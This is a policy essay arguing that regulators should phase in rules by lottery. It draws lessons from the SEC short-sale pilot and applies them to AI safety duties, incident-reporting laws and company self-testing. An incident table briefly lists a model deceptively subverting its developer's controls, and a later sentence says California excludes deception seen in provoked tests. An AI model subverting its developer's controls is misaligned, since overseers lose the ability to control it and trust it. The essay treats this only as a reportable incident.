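Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. From 1938, American rules restricted short sales while a share's price was falling. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, announced a trial suspension of the restriction for some companies. It ranked about 3,000 large companies by trading volume and picked every third one, which is close to random. In May 2005 it lifted the restriction for 986 pilot firms and kept it for roughly 2,000 others. Early studies found that lifting the restriction had little effect on prices or volatility, and in July 2007 the SEC abolished it.

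This worked well as a way of making a rule. Problems arose later, when researchers used the same trial to look for effects on many other outcomes. Black, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment*, count more than 60 papers reporting that the pilot changed how firms invested, paid their executives or looked after workers' safety, among other things. These findings are odd because the pilot had no detectable effect on share prices or on how many shares investors held short, so it gave managers little reason to react. Black and colleagues also searched press coverage and letters to the SEC for signs that managers feared the change, and found no opposition from them.

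Black and colleagues then re-examined four of the most prominent papers, fixing their sample and method before running any analysis. None of the main results was statistically significant. When they followed each paper's own methods as closely as its description allowed, two results became significant, but both were fragile. One paper had found that pilot firms manipulated their earnings less. Black and colleagues could reproduce this with the original data and code, but the effect disappeared when they matched firms on the current year's profitability instead of the previous year's. *The Road to False Positives*, by Black, Desai and colleagues, concludes that researchers keep "extensive discretion" even when the experiment is truly randomised. Weak results in four papers don't discredit the other 56 or more, though the missing mechanism is a problem for most of them.

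A separate dispute concerns the firms that kept the restriction. Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2019), in *Potential Pilot Problems*, argue that the pilot changed trading in their shares too. If $Y(1,s)$ is the average outcome for firms under the new policy when a share $s$ of all firms is under it, and $Y(0,s)$ is the average for the rest, then

$$Y(1,s)-Y(0,0) = [Y(1,s)-Y(0,s)] + [Y(0,s)-Y(0,0)]$$

The first bracket is the usual comparison between the two groups, and the second is the spillover onto firms still under the old policy. In 2005, short sellers became more aggressive in pilot shares and less aggressive in the others, probably because they switched to the shares that were cheaper to short, so the usual comparison overstated the effect. When the SEC lifted the restriction everywhere in 2007, short sellers became more aggressive even in pilot shares, whose rules hadn't changed, so the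 usual comparison understated the effect. Boehmer and colleagues suggest this happened because traders could now sell whole baskets of shares at once.

The spillover estimate comes from a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the market could explain part of it. Adjusting for market conditions gave similar results. A regulator who tests a rule on a third of firms could overstate or understate its effect when applied to all of them.

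### The case for randomising law

In *Randomizing Law*, Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin (2011) argue that governments should routinely test statutes and regulations in randomized trials. They liken most existing studies, which compare places that chose their own laws, to a drug trial in which patients choose between the medicine and the placebo. They propose that agencies publish a "randomization impact statement" on their policies, and that legislatures pass laws whose final content depends on a trial's result. Legislators who disagree about the facts could then both vote for the trial, each expecting to win, and a legislator who refused might be revealing that they object for some other reason.

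One objection to testing a rule on only some firms is that similar firms should face the same law. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked "checkerboard" statutes, such as a ban on abortion that applied only to women born in even years, because no single principle could justify both halves. Abramowicz and colleagues reply that the need to learn justifies both halves of an experiment, and that a lottery gives everyone the same chance beforehand. American courts have accepted a similar argument. In 1973 Judge Henry Friendly wrote that equal protection does not force a state "to do nothing or plunge into statewide action". The argument from the need to learn gets weaker as evidence accumulates, and *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization* (2020) adds that a random draw distributes benefits and burdens as well as producing knowledge. A phase-in is easier to defend than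 a permanent split because the unequal treatment is temporary.

Asking firms to volunteer would avoid the equality problem but ruin most trials of new safety rules, because few firms will join a trial that might impose a stricter rule on them, though they will readily join one that might relax a rule. Abramowicz and colleagues therefore favour compulsory participation.

A more practical worry is that a firm that must pay for reviewers from January may lose customers to a rival that doesn't have to until October. This is unfair to the firm, and it also biases the comparison if the customers who leave are the ones with the riskiest work, just as short sellers moved towards the pilot shares. A regulator could give the same date to all firms that compete for the same customers, for instance by randomising hospital software suppliers as one cluster and travel agents as another. That leaves fewer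 clusters, so it makes sense only where firms compete closely.

Firms can also game a trial. Legal Planet's *Regulatory Field Experiments?* (2012) warns that firms may sit out a three-month experiment or behave well until it ends, whereas a permanent rule might drive them to move elsewhere. The Regulatory Review's *Randomizing Regulation*, an essay by Abramowicz and colleagues, recommends longer trials for this reason. A phased-in rule doesn't expire, so firms gain nothing by waiting it out, but they could still lobby for a late start date. In a trial of smaller school classes, some parents persuaded schools to move their children into them, and technology companies are better equipped to lobby than parents are. Assigning start dates by public draw, with exemptions only for severe hazards, would help.

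Delay is a stronger objection for AI than for most industries. The short-selling pilot took three years from announcement to final rule. If the time horizons of AI models kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a thousandfold in that time. A one-year phase-in is more realistic, but it is acceptable only if the last firms wait no longer than they would have under an ordinary timetable.

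### Six companies and one deadline

On 29 September 2026, leaders of AI companies signed an accord on safety standards at the White House. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Deadlines followed in December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

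These commitments may be good, but nobody will be able to measure their effects by comparing companies. All the companies share a deadline, so none is scheduled to adopt later than another. They will add the safety team and the auditor at the same time, so the effects of the two can't be separated, and a company that already had a safety team may change very little. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so it is unclear when any effect would begin.

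Staggering the deadlines would have been of limited help. If the White House had randomly chosen three of the six companies to go first, there would have been only 20 possible choices. Even if all three early companies did better than all three late ones, a split that lopsided, in one direction or the other, would occur by chance 10% of the time. The companies also differ greatly. Nvidia, for example, mainly sells chips, while OpenAI runs a chatbot.

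Companies that didn't sign are a poor comparison group. Levine describes the same problem with an OSHA scheme for firms with good safety programmes. Its members have far fewer injuries than average, but firms must have a below-average injury rate to be members.

Many more companies use AI models than build the leading ones. A regulator of banks or hospitals could phase in a requirement among hundreds of them, as in the example of 240 companies. A developer could also randomise when its business customers receive a new monitoring tool. The six signatories could each randomise the order in which their teams adopt a control, then pool their results. The January standards offer an opportunity for this, as long as the companies don't introduce every control everywhere at once.

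### What the law makes companies report

To test a rule, regulators need an outcome that every firm records in the same way, and incident-reporting laws come closest to providing one. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes the main duties as of January 2026. California's SB 53 covers developers that have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. The EU's Code of Practice adds detail to the EU AI Act for developers that sign it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

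| Law | Incident | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Other critical safety incidents, such as a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
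| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The EU reports are more useful for research. They must include the root cause and the chain of events, and companies must keep the records for at least five years. California also requires large developers to send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

But these laws are meant to alert governments to serious events, which are too rare to serve as a trial's outcome. Suppose developers made ten reports one year and five the next. Even if nothing had changed, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. Milder incidents, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police, would probably fall outside both lists. California also excludes deceptive behaviour in tests designed to provoke it. Under the duties Kodama and Chen describe,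 developers don't have to report the number of agent sessions, so nobody could calculate an incident rate from the reports. And California's reporting deadline runs from when the company discovers an incident, so a developer that looks harder for incidents will have more to report.

Kodama and Chen expected New York's RAISE Act to take effect on 1 January 2027 and to require incident reports within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days California allows. The White House deadline for safety teams and auditors is the day before. It will therefore be hard to tell whether a difference between incident reports from 2026 and 2027 reflects a change in safety or in reporting.

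A regulator could fix much of this at little cost to firms in a trial. It could ask for a quarterly count of milder incidents under one definition, when each one happened, when and how staff found it, how many tasks agents attempted, and which practices the team had at the time. It should also audit a random sample of logs.

### Companies that test themselves

For now, AI companies would have to run most trials of safety practices themselves, and they have an interest in the results. Suppose 20 companies each test the same useless practice. The chance that at least one finds a statistically significant benefit is about 40%. If only companies that find a benefit publish, everyone else will see the successful trials without the ones that found no benefit.

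Advance registration would make it harder for a company to choose an analysis for the result it gives. Before drawing lots, the company would deposit a dated plan with a regulator or a public registry, stating the teams, the adoption dates, the definition of an incident, the range of exposure times and the exact analysis. The plan has to be this detailed because, in the short-selling papers, the choice of which of two years' profitability data to use was enough to create or remove a result. *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment* adds that a common way of calculating standard errors can make results look far more precise than they are, so the plan should also specify how to calculate them. Companies could still explore their data afterwards if they labelled the results as exploratory.

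Outside analysts should run the registered analysis on the original counts, not on the company's summary. The auditors required by the White House accord could do this, but each company hires its own, and an auditor who wants next year's contract may not pursue results that would embarrass the company. A regulator could appoint the analysts instead and charge the companies.

Access to data is harder to arrange. The SEC's trial was unusually open because share prices and company accounts are public, which made the doubtful papers possible but also let others check them. Incident logs contain customers' secrets and describe weaknesses that attackers could use, so publishing them in full would be reckless. Analysts could work on the logs inside a secure system and publish only totals for each group of teams. The company could ask them to remove a dangerous detail, but it should have no veto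 over the result.

Null results need a publication deadline, say six months after the last incidents have had time to surface. Companies will resist, since a published failure might help someone sue them. A regulator could promise not to base penalties on incidents that a company reports only because of a trial, while still enforcing the ordinary reporting laws in full. Without this promise, companies have a good reason not to look for incidents, though some people will see it as a gift to industry.

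### Whether rules should wait

People who want AI rules to rest on evidence disagree about what to do before the evidence exists. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that policy should follow scientific evidence and also help produce it, for example through more transparency and better monitoring of harms. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. It argues that the first rules should be ones that help uncover evidence.

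Both papers favour rules that generate information, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Regulators shouldn't have to run a trial before imposing a duty to report incidents or register trials. The papers disagree mainly about rules that require companies to do something expensive, such as having people review agents' actions.

There is a decent case for waiting to require these practices. Ontario's surgical checklists brought no significant fall in deaths or complications. Once every firm has the same practice, no firms without it are left for comparison, and firms may keep paying for something useless while they neglect something better. Large companies can also absorb the cost of a pointless rule more easily than small competitors can.

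However, demanding evidence before making a rule can be circular, because firms may have no reason to try an expensive practice until a rule makes them. Trials also cannot supply evidence about the rarest and worst outcomes, and a government that insists on evidence about current models will always be waiting for it.

Phasing a rule in by lottery avoids part of the dispute because the government acts and learns at the same time. It suits costly rules when informed people doubt their benefits, and it works best if the law says in advance which results would lead the regulator to drop the rule. For a cheap safeguard against an irreversible disaster, the government should make everyone comply by the same early date and accept that it will learn less.
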